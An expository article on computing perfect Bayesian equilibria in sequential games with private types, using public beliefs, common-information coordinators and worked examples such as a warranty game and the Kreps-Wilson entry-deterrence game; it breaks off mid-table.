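# Backward induction on public beliefs: computing equilibria in sequential games with private types

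## Why does ordinary backward induction fail when players have private types?

Backward induction solves a sequence of decisions by starting with the last one. It finds the best choice in every situation that could arise there, then steps back to the decision before, with the later choices already settled. In a game where every player sees every move, this produces an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. But in many sequential games, players have private information. Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, give online advertising auctions and energy markets as examples. Only the advertiser knows what a slot on a website is worth to it, and only the power supplier knows its production cost, so everyone else has to judge from the bids. The last decision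 in such games can't be solved first, because the best choice there depends on what earlier decisions revealed about the players' private information.

Many of these games can be solved by replacing the record of past play with a probability distribution over the players' private types, then working backward over all such distributions. This indirect approach is needed because ordinary backward induction relies on an easily overlooked property that fails when types are private.

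### When every move is visible

Slantchev (2008), in *Game Theory*, explains ordinary backward induction on a small game tree that the economist Reinhard Selten used in 1965. Player 1 moves first, choosing U or D. U ends the game with 2 for each player. D passes the move to player 2, who can choose L, which gives 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or R, which gives both players 0. Backward induction starts with the last decision, where player 2 picks L because 1 is better than 0. Replacing that decision with its payoffs, (3, 1), leaves player 1 with a choice between 3 from D and 2 from U. Player 1 therefore picks D, and the solution is D, then L.

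The tree has another equilibrium in the weaker sense of the first paragraph. Player 1 chooses U because player 2 plans to answer D with R, and player 2 loses nothing by this plan because player 1 never chooses D. Backward induction rules out the plan because player 2 would not choose R if player 1 did choose D. *Lecture 2* (Wolitzky, 2024) states the general result for finite games of perfect information, in which whoever moves knows all the earlier moves. Every such game has an equilibrium without randomisation that remains an equilibrium from every point of the tree onward. Backward induction finds it, and there is only one such equilibrium if no payoffs are tied.

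The first step is to work out that player 2 would choose L. This doesn't require knowing how likely player 1 was to choose D, because the choice at the last node depends only on the payoffs that follow it.

Backward induction still works in quite complicated games, provided the players can observe everything. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, models a chess-like game with clocks, in which a player's preparation determines which moves are available. Both players see the position, both clocks and both states of preparation, so backward induction still applies. Seven notes that the result would generally no longer follow if each player's preparation were private.

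### One decision maker, hidden state

Privacy can't be the whole trouble, though, because a lone decision maker copes perfectly well with hidden facts. Take the visible case first. Let $x$ be the state of some system, $u$ the action, $r(x,u)$ the reward, and $P(x'\mid x,u)$ the probability that the next state is $x'$. The best total reward from period $t$ to the last period $T$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

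$$V_t(x)=\max_u\Big\{r(x,u)+\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,u)\,V_{t+1}(x')\Big\},\qquad V_{T+1}=0 .$$

This is backward induction with chance added. We first compute $V_T$, which doesn't depend on any later values, then use it to compute $V_{T-1}$, and so on back to the start.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) gives an example with a hidden state. A device sends data packets over a channel that is either idle or busy, and it observes the channel only by transmitting. A transmission yields $1-c$ if the channel is idle and $-c$ if it is busy. In the paper's numerical version, the channel keeps its state from one period to the next with probability 0.75. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the channel is busy, given everything observed so far. The expected payoff from transmitting is then $1-\xi-c$. If the device stays silent, $\xi$ moves to $0.25+0.5\,\xi$. If it transmits,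 the next $\xi$ is 0.75 if the channel was busy and 0.25 if it was idle. Past observations of the channel matter only through $\xi$, so the Bellman equation can use $\xi$, together with whether a packet is waiting, in place of the unseen state.

The solutions can be quite specific. With $c=0.5$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a new packet arriving in one period out of ten, the optimal rule after finding the channel busy is to hold the packet until the seventh period, when $\xi$ has fallen to about 0.504. The attempt still loses about 0.004 on average, but what it reveals about the channel presumably makes up for the loss.

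Why may a belief stand in for the state here? Let $b(x)$ be the decision maker's belief after a history $h$ of observations and actions, and let $g(u\mid h)$ be the probability with which the policy selects $u$ after that history. Conditioning on the action gives

$$\mathbb P(x\mid h,u)=\frac{b(x)\,g(u\mid h)}{\sum_{x'}b(x')\,g(u\mid h)}=b(x).$$

The decision maker chose $u$ based on $h$ alone, so the choice adds no information about $x$ beyond what is in $h$, and the policy $g$ cancels. After the system moves and a new observation $y$ arrives, the new belief in state $x'$ is proportional to $P(y\mid x',u)\sum_x P(x'\mid x,u)\,b(x)$, which does not contain $g$ either. Two decision makers with different policies therefore hold the same belief if they take the same actions and see the same observations.

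*On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proves this independence for a setting in which the controller plans with a model of the actual system. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) restates the classical result that some optimal policy uses the history only through the belief, and that the Bellman equation finds this policy one belief at a time. Mahajan and Mannan identify the absence of $g$ as the critical point, because if expected future reward given the belief does not depend on past policy, one can look for the best action at each belief separately instead of searching over entire policies. They add that this independence fails when there are several controllers who know different things.

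### Types and equilibrium

A player's *type* is the private information they have that affects payoffs, such as their cost or the quality of their product, and it may change over time. An *information set* is a set of points in the game tree that the player whose turn it is cannot tell apart. For example, if a buyer doesn't know whether a seller's product is good or defective, the points for those two cases are in the same information set.

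Backward induction works on subgames, and information sets can eliminate them. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single point, contains everything after it and cuts through no information set, so one can analyse it as a separate game. Wolitzky observes that games in which players are unsure of each other's types have no subgames except the whole game. The buyer's decision isn't a separate game, because its payoffs depend on which of the two points play has reached, and the buyer needs probabilities for those points.

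Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities. The revised probability of a type is its prior probability times the probability that this type would act as observed, divided by the same product summed over all types. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* puts the two ingredients together: it consists of strategies and beliefs such that each strategy is optimal after every history given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. (After a move that the strategies rule out, the rule would divide by zero, and the several definitions in use differ mainly in what they allow there.)

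For games without private types, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole introduced a simpler notion, *Markov perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is optimal after every history and depends on that history only through a payoff-relevant state. Vasal and colleagues cite models of an industry in which firms enter, invest and exit. If everyone can see the state, one can compute such an equilibrium backward, state by state, much as with the Bellman equation. When types are private, a belief about them could replace the state, as the device's belief about its channel did, but in a game that belief may depend on the players' strategies.

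### The warranty

A seller's product is good or bad with probability 1/2 each, and only the seller knows which. A good seller always offers a warranty. A bad seller offers one with probability $y$. The buyer sees whether there is a warranty and then buys or walks away. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's belief that the product is good, once a warranty is on the table, is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot 1}{\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot y}=\frac{1}{1+y}.$$

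Suppose buying a good product is worth 1 to the buyer and buying a bad one is worth $-2$. If the buyer believes the product is good with probability $q$, buying is worth $q-2(1-q)=3q-2$ on average, so the buyer buys only when $q$ is at least 2/3.

Backward induction starts with the last move, but the buyer's decision can't be settled from the payoffs that follow it, even though they are all known. It also depends on $y$, the probability that a bad seller offers a warranty. If $y=0.2$, the belief is 0.83 and the buyer buys, but if $y=0.8$, the belief is 0.56 and the buyer walks away. In Selten's tree, by contrast, player 2 could ignore how likely player 1 was to choose D.

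Starting from the seller's side doesn't help, because the seller's best choice depends on the buyer's. Suppose a bad seller gains 1 from a sale under warranty, loses 1 by offering a warranty but making no sale, and gets 0 by offering no warranty. If the buyer will buy, a bad seller always offers a warranty, so $y=1$. The buyer's belief that the seller is good is then 1/2, and the buyer refuses. But if the buyer will refuse, a bad seller never offers a warranty, so $y=0$, the belief is 1, and the buyer buys. Computing one best reply after another therefore repeats this cycle forever.

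We have to solve for the two choices together. Neither a sure sale nor a sure refusal can be part of an equilibrium, so the buyer must be indifferent, which requires a belief of 2/3 and therefore $y=1/2$. A bad seller who randomises must also be indifferent, which requires the buyer to buy with probability 1/2. A good seller earns 2 from a sale and loses 1 without one, so he expects 1/2 from the warranty and always offers it. Slantchev solves a game of wrapped gifts with the same structure, in which the recipient's indifference determines how often the giver bluffs and the bluffer's indifference determines how often the recipient accepts.

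Suppose that a testing machine replaces the seller and certifies every good product and half of the bad ones. A certificate again produces a belief of 2/3, but the 1/2 is now a fixed property of the machine, which anyone can look up before considering the buyers. A lone decision maker is in this position. The bad seller, however, chooses the 1/2, and that choice depends on what the buyer will do.

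In the formulas the difference is one symbol. Write $\theta$ for the seller's type and $a$ for the seller's action. The seller's strategy depends on $\theta$, so an observer's belief after seeing $a$ is

$$\mathbb P(\theta\mid h,a)=\frac{b(\theta)\,g(a\mid h,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}b(\theta')\,g(a\mid h,\theta')},$$

and $g$ no longer cancels. Economists call this effect of an action on what others believe about the actor's type *signalling*. Vasal and colleagues trace it back to Michael Spence's model of workers who use education to demonstrate ability, and list warranties among the later cases, along with large insurance deductibles and the antlers of deer.

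This difficulty arises only when players' private information stays relevant and hidden beyond the current period, and their actions partly reveal it. If nature draws new types each period, independently of the past, then learning a rival's type today is useless tomorrow. The same is true if everyone learns all the types one period later. Vasal and colleagues note that Markov perfect equilibrium still applies in both cases.

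### Many periods

With two moves the warranty game takes a few lines of algebra. With more periods, two difficulties grow together.

One reason ordinary backward induction fails is that, with private types, strategies and beliefs depend on each other across the whole game. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information*, describe how a player's strategy in any period depends on later strategies, which determine the payoffs still to come, and on earlier strategies, which determine what past actions revealed. If the plan for period 9 changes, a different action may become optimal in period 3. That changes what the period 3 action reveals, and so changes the beliefs in period 9 for which the plan was made. One therefore can't solve period 9 first and keep that solution fixed while solving earlier periods. Strategies and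 beliefs for all periods are instead the solution of a single fixed-point equation, which has the unknown on both sides. Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Equilibria for games with asymmetric information*, sums up the consequence as "no time decomposition". Every finite game has a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as Slantchev records, but the difficulty is finding one without searching over the entire game at once.

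The other difficulty is that a strategy has to specify what to do after each history, and the number of histories grows exponentially. Two players with two actions each can produce four action pairs per period, so by period 10 there are $4^9$, or 262,144, possible public histories. If a player's own type can also switch between two values from period to period, that player has $2^{10}$ possible type sequences. A strategy for period 10 alone then needs about 268 million entries, one for each combination of public history and type sequence. The lone decision maker faced the same growth and avoided it by keeping only the belief. Doing so in a game brings back the first difficulty, because the belief depends on the strategies one is trying to find.

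### Solving for every belief

We can't solve the buyer's problem without knowing $y$, but we can solve it for each possible belief $q$ without predicting which belief will arise. The buyer should buy if $q$ is above 2/3, refuse if it is below 2/3, and do either if it is exactly 2/3. This rule covers every belief the seller's behaviour could produce, and we can state it without specifying the seller's strategy.

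Now step back one period and treat the prior in the same way. Let the seller be good with probability $\pi$, where $\pi$ may be any number between 0 and 1. If $\pi$ is above 2/3, the buyer buys even when all sellers offer warranties, so $y=1$. If it lies between 0 and 2/3, the belief after a warranty must again be exactly 2/3, and Bayes' rule gives

$$y=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\pi)}.$$

A prior of 0.2 gives $y=0.125$, a prior of 0.4 gives 1/3, and a prior of 0.6 gives 0.75. Some circularity remains, because $y$ and the belief after a warranty must be consistent, and because the buyer, who is indifferent at a belief of 2/3, must randomize in the one proportion that keeps a bad seller indifferent. But we can now resolve it within one period, separately for each prior. If there were an earlier period, its players could take the solutions for all priors as given.

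According to Anastasopoulos, beliefs can be separated from strategies by computing what players would do at every possible belief, not only at those the equilibrium will produce. In the algorithm of Vasal and colleagues, a backward pass builds a table of strategies, period by period, for every belief about the types that the players could hold in common. A forward pass then starts from the actual prior, reads off the strategies, updates the belief by Bayes' rule after each action, and looks up the next entry. In the warranty example, the prior is 1/2, the table gives $y=1/2$, and a warranty moves the belief to 2/3.

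## How can a public belief replace the history of play?

The table for the warranty game has one entry for each belief and no column for earlier play. In a game with many periods, using such a table means discarding the record of past actions and keeping only a few probabilities. Whether players can safely do this depends on who observes what. The argument comes from the study of teams, whose members share a goal but have different information.

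### A coordinator who sees only the public part

A player's information at any moment has a common part, which all players have observed, and a private part, which is the rest. If each player sees all actions but only their own type, the past actions are common and the types are private.

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* uses a small team problem to show the benefit of this split. Two team members each see a shared signal and a private signal, then choose an action. Every signal and action takes one of two values. A strategy specifies an action for each of the four combinations of shared and private signal, so each member has $2^4=16$ strategies and the team has $16^2=256$ pairs to compare.

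Suppose a coordinator sees only the shared signal. The coordinator can't pick the actions directly, because good actions depend on the private signals, but can give each member a rule, called a *prescription*, such as "do this if your private signal is 0, and that if it is 1". Each member has four possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal and 32 in total. The coordinator finds the same optimum as before, because a strategy is a list of prescriptions, one for each value of the shared signal, and the team's expected cost is a sum with a separate term for each value.

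In a game, a prescription may also randomise. It assigns each possible type $x^i$ of player $i$ a probability distribution over actions $a^i$, written $\gamma^i(a^i\mid x^i)$.

Players with conflicting aims would not accept a single coordinator, so Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, give each player a separate one, called a "virtual player". The virtual player has the same payoff as the real player, sees only the common information and issues that player's prescriptions. Every strategy in the real game corresponds to exactly one strategy of the virtual player, and the two produce the same actions and payoffs. A profitable deviation in one game is therefore profitable in the other, so both games have the same Nash equilibria. Because the virtual players all have the same information, their game is much closer to one that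 ordinary backward induction can solve, although they choose whole rules instead of single actions.

### One belief for each player

The common information still grows every period. To shorten it, Vasal and colleagues use a model in which everyone sees all actions and the players' types are independent. Player $i$'s first type is drawn from $Q_1^i$. The next type, $x'$, is drawn from $Q^i(x'\mid x,a)$, which may depend on the player's current type $x$ and everyone's actions $a$, but not on the other players' types. Payoffs may depend on all types and actions, so players see them only when the game ends, because seeing them earlier could reveal a rival's type.

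The probability of a given sequence of types and actions is then

$$\prod_i\Big[Q^i_1(x^i_1)\prod_{n=1}^{t-1} g^i_n(a^i_n\mid a_{1:n-1},x^i_{1:n})\,Q^i(x^i_{n+1}\mid x^i_n,a_n)\Big],$$

where $g^i$ is player $i$'s strategy and $a_{1:n-1}$ is the list of all actions before period $n$. Each bracket contains the types of one player only. Actions appear in all the brackets, but everyone has seen them, so they are fixed numbers. Given the public history, the players' types are therefore independent, and the public belief is a product of one belief per player, $\pi_t(x_t)=\prod_i\pi^i_t(x^i_t)$. This holds for all strategies, whether or not they form an equilibrium.

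Each factor also has its own update. After the actions $a_t$, Bayes' rule and the change of type give

$$\pi^i_{t+1}(x')=\frac{\sum_{x}\pi^i_t(x)\,\gamma^i_t(a^i_t\mid x)\,Q^i(x'\mid x,a_t)}{\sum_{x}\pi^i_t(x)\,\gamma^i_t(a^i_t\mid x)} .$$

Take a power supplier whose cost is low or high with probability 1/2 each and stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.8. The prescription is to bid low with probability 0.9 if the cost is low and 0.3 if it is high. A low bid raises the probability of a low cost to $0.45/0.60=0.75$. Since the cost may then change, the belief for the next period is $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.25=0.65$. A high bid lowers the probability to 0.125, and the next belief is 0.275. (After an action that no type would have taken, Vasal and colleagues leave the belief as it was, apart from the change of type, and note that other conventions would produce other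 equilibria.)

The belief update depends only on the current belief, the prescription and the action, not on the strategy that selected the prescription or anything that happened earlier. The prescription is the coordinator's action, so the coordinator's strategy cancels out of the update, just as the policy did for the lone decision maker.

Real players, however, never see the prescriptions their rivals follow, so the public belief has to use the ones everybody expects. If a low-cost supplier secretly always bids high, the others still update with 0.9 and 0.3, and after one bid they put the probability of a low cost at 0.275. But the deviation distorts only the factor for the supplier's own type, which the supplier already knows, and the factors for the rivals remain correct. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018) prove a more general version of this in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision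 Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II*. As long as the others play as expected and players forget nothing, what a player believes about the state and the others' information doesn't depend on that player's actual strategy.

### What is lost by forgetting?

Even if a belief is easy to update, players may still need the rest of the record. Vasal and colleagues prove two lemmas about whether they do, one for a player's own past types and one for the public history.

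A supplier could make today's bid depend on last year's cost as well as on today's. Suppose that, after some public history, three quarters of the suppliers with low costs today also had low costs last year and now bid low with probability 0.9. The remaining quarter had high costs last year and bid low with probability 0.5. Overall, a supplier with a low cost today bids low with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.5=0.8$. The supplier can instead use 0.8 whatever last year's cost was, and rivals will see low bids as often as before after every public history. According to the first lemma, a player can always drop past types like this, whatever the others do, without changing the probabilities of the current types and actions in any period. Expected payoffs also stay the same, because current payoffs don't depend on past types. The new strategy can be constructed from that player's old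 strategy alone.

The second lemma replaces the public history with the public belief. If several histories lead to the same belief, the coordinator randomly picks one of them, in proportion to its likelihood, and uses the prescription that followed it. The resulting strategies depend only on the belief and current types, but they give the same probabilities of types and actions in each period as the original strategies, so all players' payoffs are unchanged.

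The proof allows the coordinator to draw the prescriptions for all players in a single lottery, and a two-player example shows why it needs to. Each player has only one possible type, so the public belief never changes. In period 2 both choose A or B. If both choose A, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose B, they get 1 and 2, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. In period 1 each picks heads or tails at random, with no effect on payoffs, and they have agreed to play A if the picks match and B if they don't. Each player's expected payoff is then 1.5. If their strategies depend only on the belief, they can't use the picks to coordinate, and if they randomise separately, their choices will sometimes differ. They can prevent this only by always playing A or always playing B, and neither gives both players 1.5. The lemma therefore requires a lottery that all players can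 observe.

Even with such a lottery, the lemma only covers payoffs when everyone follows the new strategies. Vasal and colleagues warn that an equilibrium may stop being one after the conversion, because each player's new strategy is built from the old strategies of all players. A deviation by one player in the original game doesn't correspond to a deviation by one player in the converted game.

The A-or-B game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose player 1 decides in period 1 whether to take an extra 0.5. If player 1 leaves it, both play A in period 2, and if player 1 takes it, both play B. Leaving it gives player 1 a total of 2 and taking it gives 1.5, so player 1 leaves it. In the belief-based version of this equilibrium, player 1 still leaves the 0.5 and both play A, with the same payoffs of 2 and 1. But player 2 now plays A whether or not player 1 takes the 0.5, so player 1 would do better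 to take it and get 2.5. The threat to play B is lost because it depended on player 1's earlier move, which a belief about types does not record.

For a team, reproducing the payoffs is enough. Nayyar and colleagues first solve the team's problem as if the virtual players could see each other's past prescriptions. The team members can work out these prescriptions from the plan they agreed on, so they don't need to see them. In a game, a player may have departed from the plan without anyone noticing, and the payoffs can then depend on whether the virtual players see past prescriptions.

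A weaker property does carry over to games. Tavafoghi and colleagues show that if all other players use only the public belief and their current private information, and everyone updates that belief using the expected strategies, then the remaining player has a best reply of the same form and gains nothing by using more of the history. Vasal and colleagues accordingly test their equilibria against every deviation, including those that use the entire history.

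### When strategies do not affect the belief

In some games, the public belief depends on the public history but not on which strategies produced it. Nayyar and colleagues assume this, so the update has the form $\pi_{t+1}=F(\pi_t,z_{t+1})$, where $z_{t+1}$ is the information that became public since the previous period. The update doesn't include the players' prescriptions, so strategies can depend on beliefs without beliefs also depending on strategies.

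A public belief can replace the history of play when players learn each other's types one period late. Suppose the warranty seller meets a buyer in every period, the product's quality stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.8, and everyone learns at the end of each period whether the product was good. Tomorrow's buyer then starts with a 0.8 probability that the product is good if today's was good, and 0.2 if it was bad. This belief doesn't depend on how often bad sellers offer warranties.

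In the last period, the solutions of the one-period warranty game apply. At a belief of 0.8, the buyer always buys, so a good seller earns 2 and a bad one earns 1. At a belief of 0.2, the buyer accepts a warranty half the time, so a good seller expects 1/2 and a bad one expects 0.

One period earlier, a seller with a good product expects $0.8\times2+0.2\times1=1.8$ from the last period, and a seller with a bad product expects $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0=0.1$. Today's warranty decision doesn't affect either number, so the seller faces the one-period game again with a constant added to the payoff. If the first buyer starts with a belief of 1/2, a bad seller offers a warranty half the time, as before.

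In general, each stage is a one-period *Bayesian game*, in which nature draws the players' types from a known distribution and each player sees their own type and acts once. For every belief $\pi$, the algorithm of Nayyar and colleagues solves the Bayesian game with types distributed according to $\pi$ and payoffs

$$R^i(x,a)+V^i_{t+1}\big(F(\pi,z_{t+1})\big).$$

Here $V^i_{t+1}$ is the virtual player's expected payoff from the next period on, averaged over the real player's possible types. The algorithm computes it for each period, starting from the last and working backward.

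Actions can still influence future beliefs in these games by changing the state. In a two-period example from Nayyar and colleagues, the state is 0 or 1. One player sees it exactly, and the other gets a signal that is wrong one time in three. Everything becomes public a period later. If the players choose different actions, the next state is 1 with probability 3/5. If they choose the same action, that probability is 3/4 if the current state was 0 and 1/2 if it was 1. So only three beliefs about the state are possible in the second period.

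The players minimise costs. In the second period, both choosing action 1 is an equilibrium at every belief. Player 1's expected cost is then the probability that the state is 1, and player 2's cost is zero. Adding these costs to those of the first period gives an equilibrium in which each player chooses the opposite of what they observe. The expected total costs are 47/60 for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. Player 1 has to consider how the actions will affect the state, but cannot mislead player 2 about it.

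If there are finitely many types and actions, each stage is a finite Bayesian game, which always has an equilibrium when players may randomise. One can therefore choose an equilibrium for each belief, record its values and do the same for the previous period. Nayyar and colleagues conclude that every finite game satisfying their assumptions has a belief-based equilibrium. This argument fails if the belief update depends on the prescription, and the recursion may then have no solution.

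Even a two-period delay is too long in general, because everyone sees yesterday's action while the observation it was based on is still private. But the delay can have any length if actions don't influence the state and the public record contains only observations, because actions then stay hidden and reveal nothing. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) makes the same assumption for a planning algorithm that works backward through every possible set of common information.

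Nayyar and colleagues call strategy independence their most restrictive assumption. Without it, a virtual player who has secretly deviated can compute two beliefs, the correct one and the one the rival still uses to choose prescriptions, and the best reply may depend on both. With independent types and observed actions, the two beliefs differ only about what the real player already knows, so belief-based equilibria remain possible.

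### When does an action signal?

Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, show how to tell which games have this problem. They call information payoff-relevant to a player if it directly affects that player's expected payoff from then on, with everything else held fixed. This gives four environments, depending on whose payoffs a player's current private information affects.

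| Environment | Holder's own payoff | Other players' payoffs from the next period on | Does signalling occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Relevant now and later | Irrelevant | Yes |
| (b) | Irrelevant | Relevant | Only if the holder gains from it |
| (c) | Relevant | Relevant | Only if the holder gains from it |
| (d) | Irrelevant from the next period on | Irrelevant | No |

A supplier with a lasting private cost belongs in environment (a). The cost doesn't directly affect a rival's profit, but a rival who can infer it from one bid can better predict later ones. Environment (b) includes games of cheap talk, where an informed player sends messages that don't directly affect payoffs. These games can have some equilibria in which the messages are informative and others in which everyone ignores them.

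In (c), the holder has a direct reason to act on the information and may also care what others learn from it. Team members often signal to each other because it helps them all. The warranty game also fits here, since quality matters to both seller and buyer, and a warranty is informative only at priors below 2/3.

Ouyang and colleagues place the games of Nayyar and colleagues in (d). Players in these games can still use irrelevant information to coordinate, for example on when to punish someone, and this can create further equilibria. Ouyang and colleagues don't count this coordination as signalling, because it conveys nothing about private information that matters for payoffs.

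### Correlated types, hidden actions and beliefs about beliefs

Writing the public belief as a product of separate beliefs about each player requires independent types and public actions. Suppose two firms' types are correlated. Both have low costs with probability 0.4, both have high costs with probability 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. An outsider thinks each firm has low costs with probability 0.5, but a low-cost firm thinks its rival has low costs with probability 0.8, and a high-cost firm thinks so with probability 0.2. One firm's action also changes the public belief about the other. If only a low-cost firm would make a certain bid, that bid raises the public probability that its rival has low costs from 0.5 to 0.8.

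Vasal (2018), in *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states*, handles this case for types that never change. The public state is now the joint distribution over all types, and each player conditions it on their own type. Backward induction over these joint beliefs is still possible, but the beliefs are much larger. For ten players with two types each, specifying a joint belief takes 1,023 numbers, compared with ten when the types are independent. Vasal only conjectures that belief-based strategies can still reproduce every payoff profile.

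Correlation also makes deviations harder to handle. If a low-cost firm makes a bid that only high-cost firms were expected to make, the public probability that it has low costs drops to zero, and the firm can no longer derive its belief about its rival by conditioning the public belief on its own type. With independent types it wouldn't need to condition on its type, because its belief about the rival would be the same for either type.

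Hidden actions can make players' independent types correlated in the public belief. Suppose that two firms independently have low or high costs with equal probability, and that low-cost firms build a plant and high-cost firms don't. If the public learns that exactly one plant was built, but not which firm built it, each firm still has low costs with probability 1/2, but exactly one of them does. Multiplying the separate beliefs would wrongly give a probability of 1/4 that both have low costs.

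Players also know their own past actions. Suppose everyone expects a firm to service a shared machine, which would then work with probability 0.9, but the firm secretly skips the service and the true probability is 0.5. The firm's belief about the machine now differs from the public one. To handle such cases, Tavafoghi and colleagues define *sufficient private information*, a summary of a player's private record that the player can update each period. The summary must predict the player's current payoff, the next public news, and all players' current and next summaries as well as the full record does. The public belief is then a distribution over the state and everyone's summaries.

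This approach assumes that if one player can detect a deviation, all players can detect it at the same time from the common information. Otherwise, one player might know that someone had departed from the expected strategies while the others kept using those strategies to update their beliefs.

A different difficulty arises when players each receive private, noisy signals about the same unknown state $V$, as in *Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, 2020). If a rival acts on a private belief about $V$, a player needs a belief about that belief to predict the rival. The rival has to do the same, so each player also needs a belief about the other's belief about their own belief, and so on without an obvious end.

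In their model the chain stops at the second step, because the signals are independent once $V$ is given. Let $V$ be good or bad with equal probability, and let each player receive one signal that is correct with probability 0.8. A player's belief that $V$ is good is then either 0.8 or 0.2. Everyone can work out how likely a rival is to hold each belief *if* $V$ is good, and how likely *if* it is bad. Write this public conditional distribution as $\pi^j(\xi^j\mid v)$, where $\xi^j$ is the rival's belief about $V$. Player $i$, whose own belief is $\xi^i$, then gives the rival's belief the probability

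$$\sum_v \xi^i(v)\,\pi^j(\xi^j\mid v).$$

A player whose belief is 0.8 assigns probability $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ to the rival's belief also being 0.8. A player whose belief is 0.2 assigns probability 0.32 to the rival's belief being 0.8. This second-level belief is a known function of the player's first-level belief, so further levels add no information.

Strategies can therefore depend on the player's own belief about $V$ and the public conditional distribution, and Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos find the equilibria by backward recursion over these. But the public state is now a distribution over beliefs, and the number of possible beliefs grows with each signal. After ten such signals, a player's belief can take 11 values even if the actions reveal nothing. If the signals are not independent given $V$, the formula fails, because a player's own signals then carry information about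 the rival's belief beyond the information they carry about $V$. For general games without a suitable common-information structure, *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026) reports that there is no known way to solve one period at a time.

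## How does the recursion work when only one player has a secret?

In the simplest game where actions signal, only one player has a private type, which takes one of two values and never changes. The public belief is then a single number. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solve such a game backward by hand. A monopolist faces a series of potential entrants, one at a time. Each potential entrant knows all earlier moves and either enters or stays out. If it enters, the monopolist can fight, for instance by starting a price war, or acquiesce.

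| Outcome | Entrant's payoff | Weak monopolist's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | $0$ | $a$ |
| Entrant enters, monopolist acquiesces | $b$ | $0$ |
| Entrant enters, monopolist fights | $b-1$ | $-1$ |

Here $0 < b < 1$ and $a > 1$. The monopolist may instead be tough, in which case it prefers fighting to acquiescing and always fights. Only the monopolist knows its type. Let $p$ be the public belief that it is tough and $n$ the number of entrants left, including the one about to decide.

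### If everyone knows the monopolist is weak

Reinhard Selten, who devised the game, studied it without private types, so ordinary backward induction works. A weak monopolist won't fight the last entrant, because fighting lowers its payoff by 1 and there are no later entrants to deter, so the last entrant enters. Fighting the second-to-last entrant wouldn't change that, so the monopolist acquiesces there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first entrant. All the entrants enter and the monopolist earns nothing.

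Selten called this result a paradox. Even an entrant who has watched the monopolist fight nine times in a row should expect it to acquiesce the tenth time, because past fights don't affect the monopolist's best choice now. When the monopolist has a private type, its past actions affect that choice through $p$.

### The last two entrants

If an entrant expects a fight with probability $f$, counting both types, entering is worth $b(1-f)+(b-1)f=b-f$. It enters if $f$ is below $b$.

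With one entrant left, only a tough monopolist fights, so $f=p$. The entrant enters if $p<b$, stays out if $p>b$, and is indifferent if $p=b$. The value function of the weak monopolist is therefore

$$V_1(p)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p<b,\\ \text{anything from } 0 \text{ to } a & \text{if } p=b,\\ a & \text{if } p>b.\end{cases}$$

Now let two entrants be left, and suppose the first of them has entered. If the monopolist acquiesces, everyone knows it is weak, and it earns nothing now or later. If it fights, it pays 1 and the belief rises to

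$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,y},$$

where $y$ is the probability with which entrants expect a weak monopolist to fight.

If $p$ is above $b$, fighting keeps the last entrant out whatever $y$ is. The weak monopolist gains $a-1$ by fighting, so it always fights.

If $p$ is below $b$, a weak monopolist must randomise, like the bad seller in the warranty game. If it were sure to fight, fighting would not deter the last entrant, so it would rather acquiesce. If it were sure to acquiesce, a fight would prove toughness, so it would rather fight. It will randomise only if fighting and acquiescing give it the same payoff, which requires $V_1(p')=1$. Since $a$ is greater than 1, $V_1$ can equal 1 only at $p'=b$, and only if the last entrant stays out with probability $1/a$ at that belief.

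Setting $p'=b$ gives

$$y=\frac{p\,(1-b)}{(1-p)\,b}.$$

The total probability of a fight is then $p+(1-p)y=p/b$. The entrant compares this with $b$ and enters if $p$ is below $b^2$.

### Any number of entrants

The same steps work for every earlier period. Suppose that with $n-1$ entrants left, the weak monopolist's value is 0 below the belief $b^{n-1}$, at least $a$ above it, and anything from 0 to $a$ exactly at it. With $n$ left and $p$ below $b^{n-1}$, a weak monopolist must again randomise, a fight must lift the belief to exactly $b^{n-1}$, and so

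$$y_n(p)=\frac{p\,(1-b^{n-1})}{(1-p)\,b^{n-1}}.$$

If $p$ is at or above $b^{n-1}$, the weak monopolist always fights. If $p$ is below $b^{n-1}$, the entrant expects a fight with probability $p/b^{n-1}$, so it enters if $p$ is below $b^n$. The value function again has the assumed shape, with its jump at $b^n$, so the same argument applies to the preceding period.

The thresholds fall as the number of remaining entrants rises. With many entrants still to come, a weak monopolist would lose so much by acquiescing that even a slight chance that the monopolist is tough keeps entrants out.

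### Ten entrants

Let $b=0.5$, let the prior probability of toughness be 0.1, and let there be ten entrants.

| Entrants left | Threshold $0.5^n$ | Belief | Entrant | Weak monopolist, if there is entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | 0.031 or less | 0.1 | stays out | fights |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | stays out | fights with probability 7/9 |
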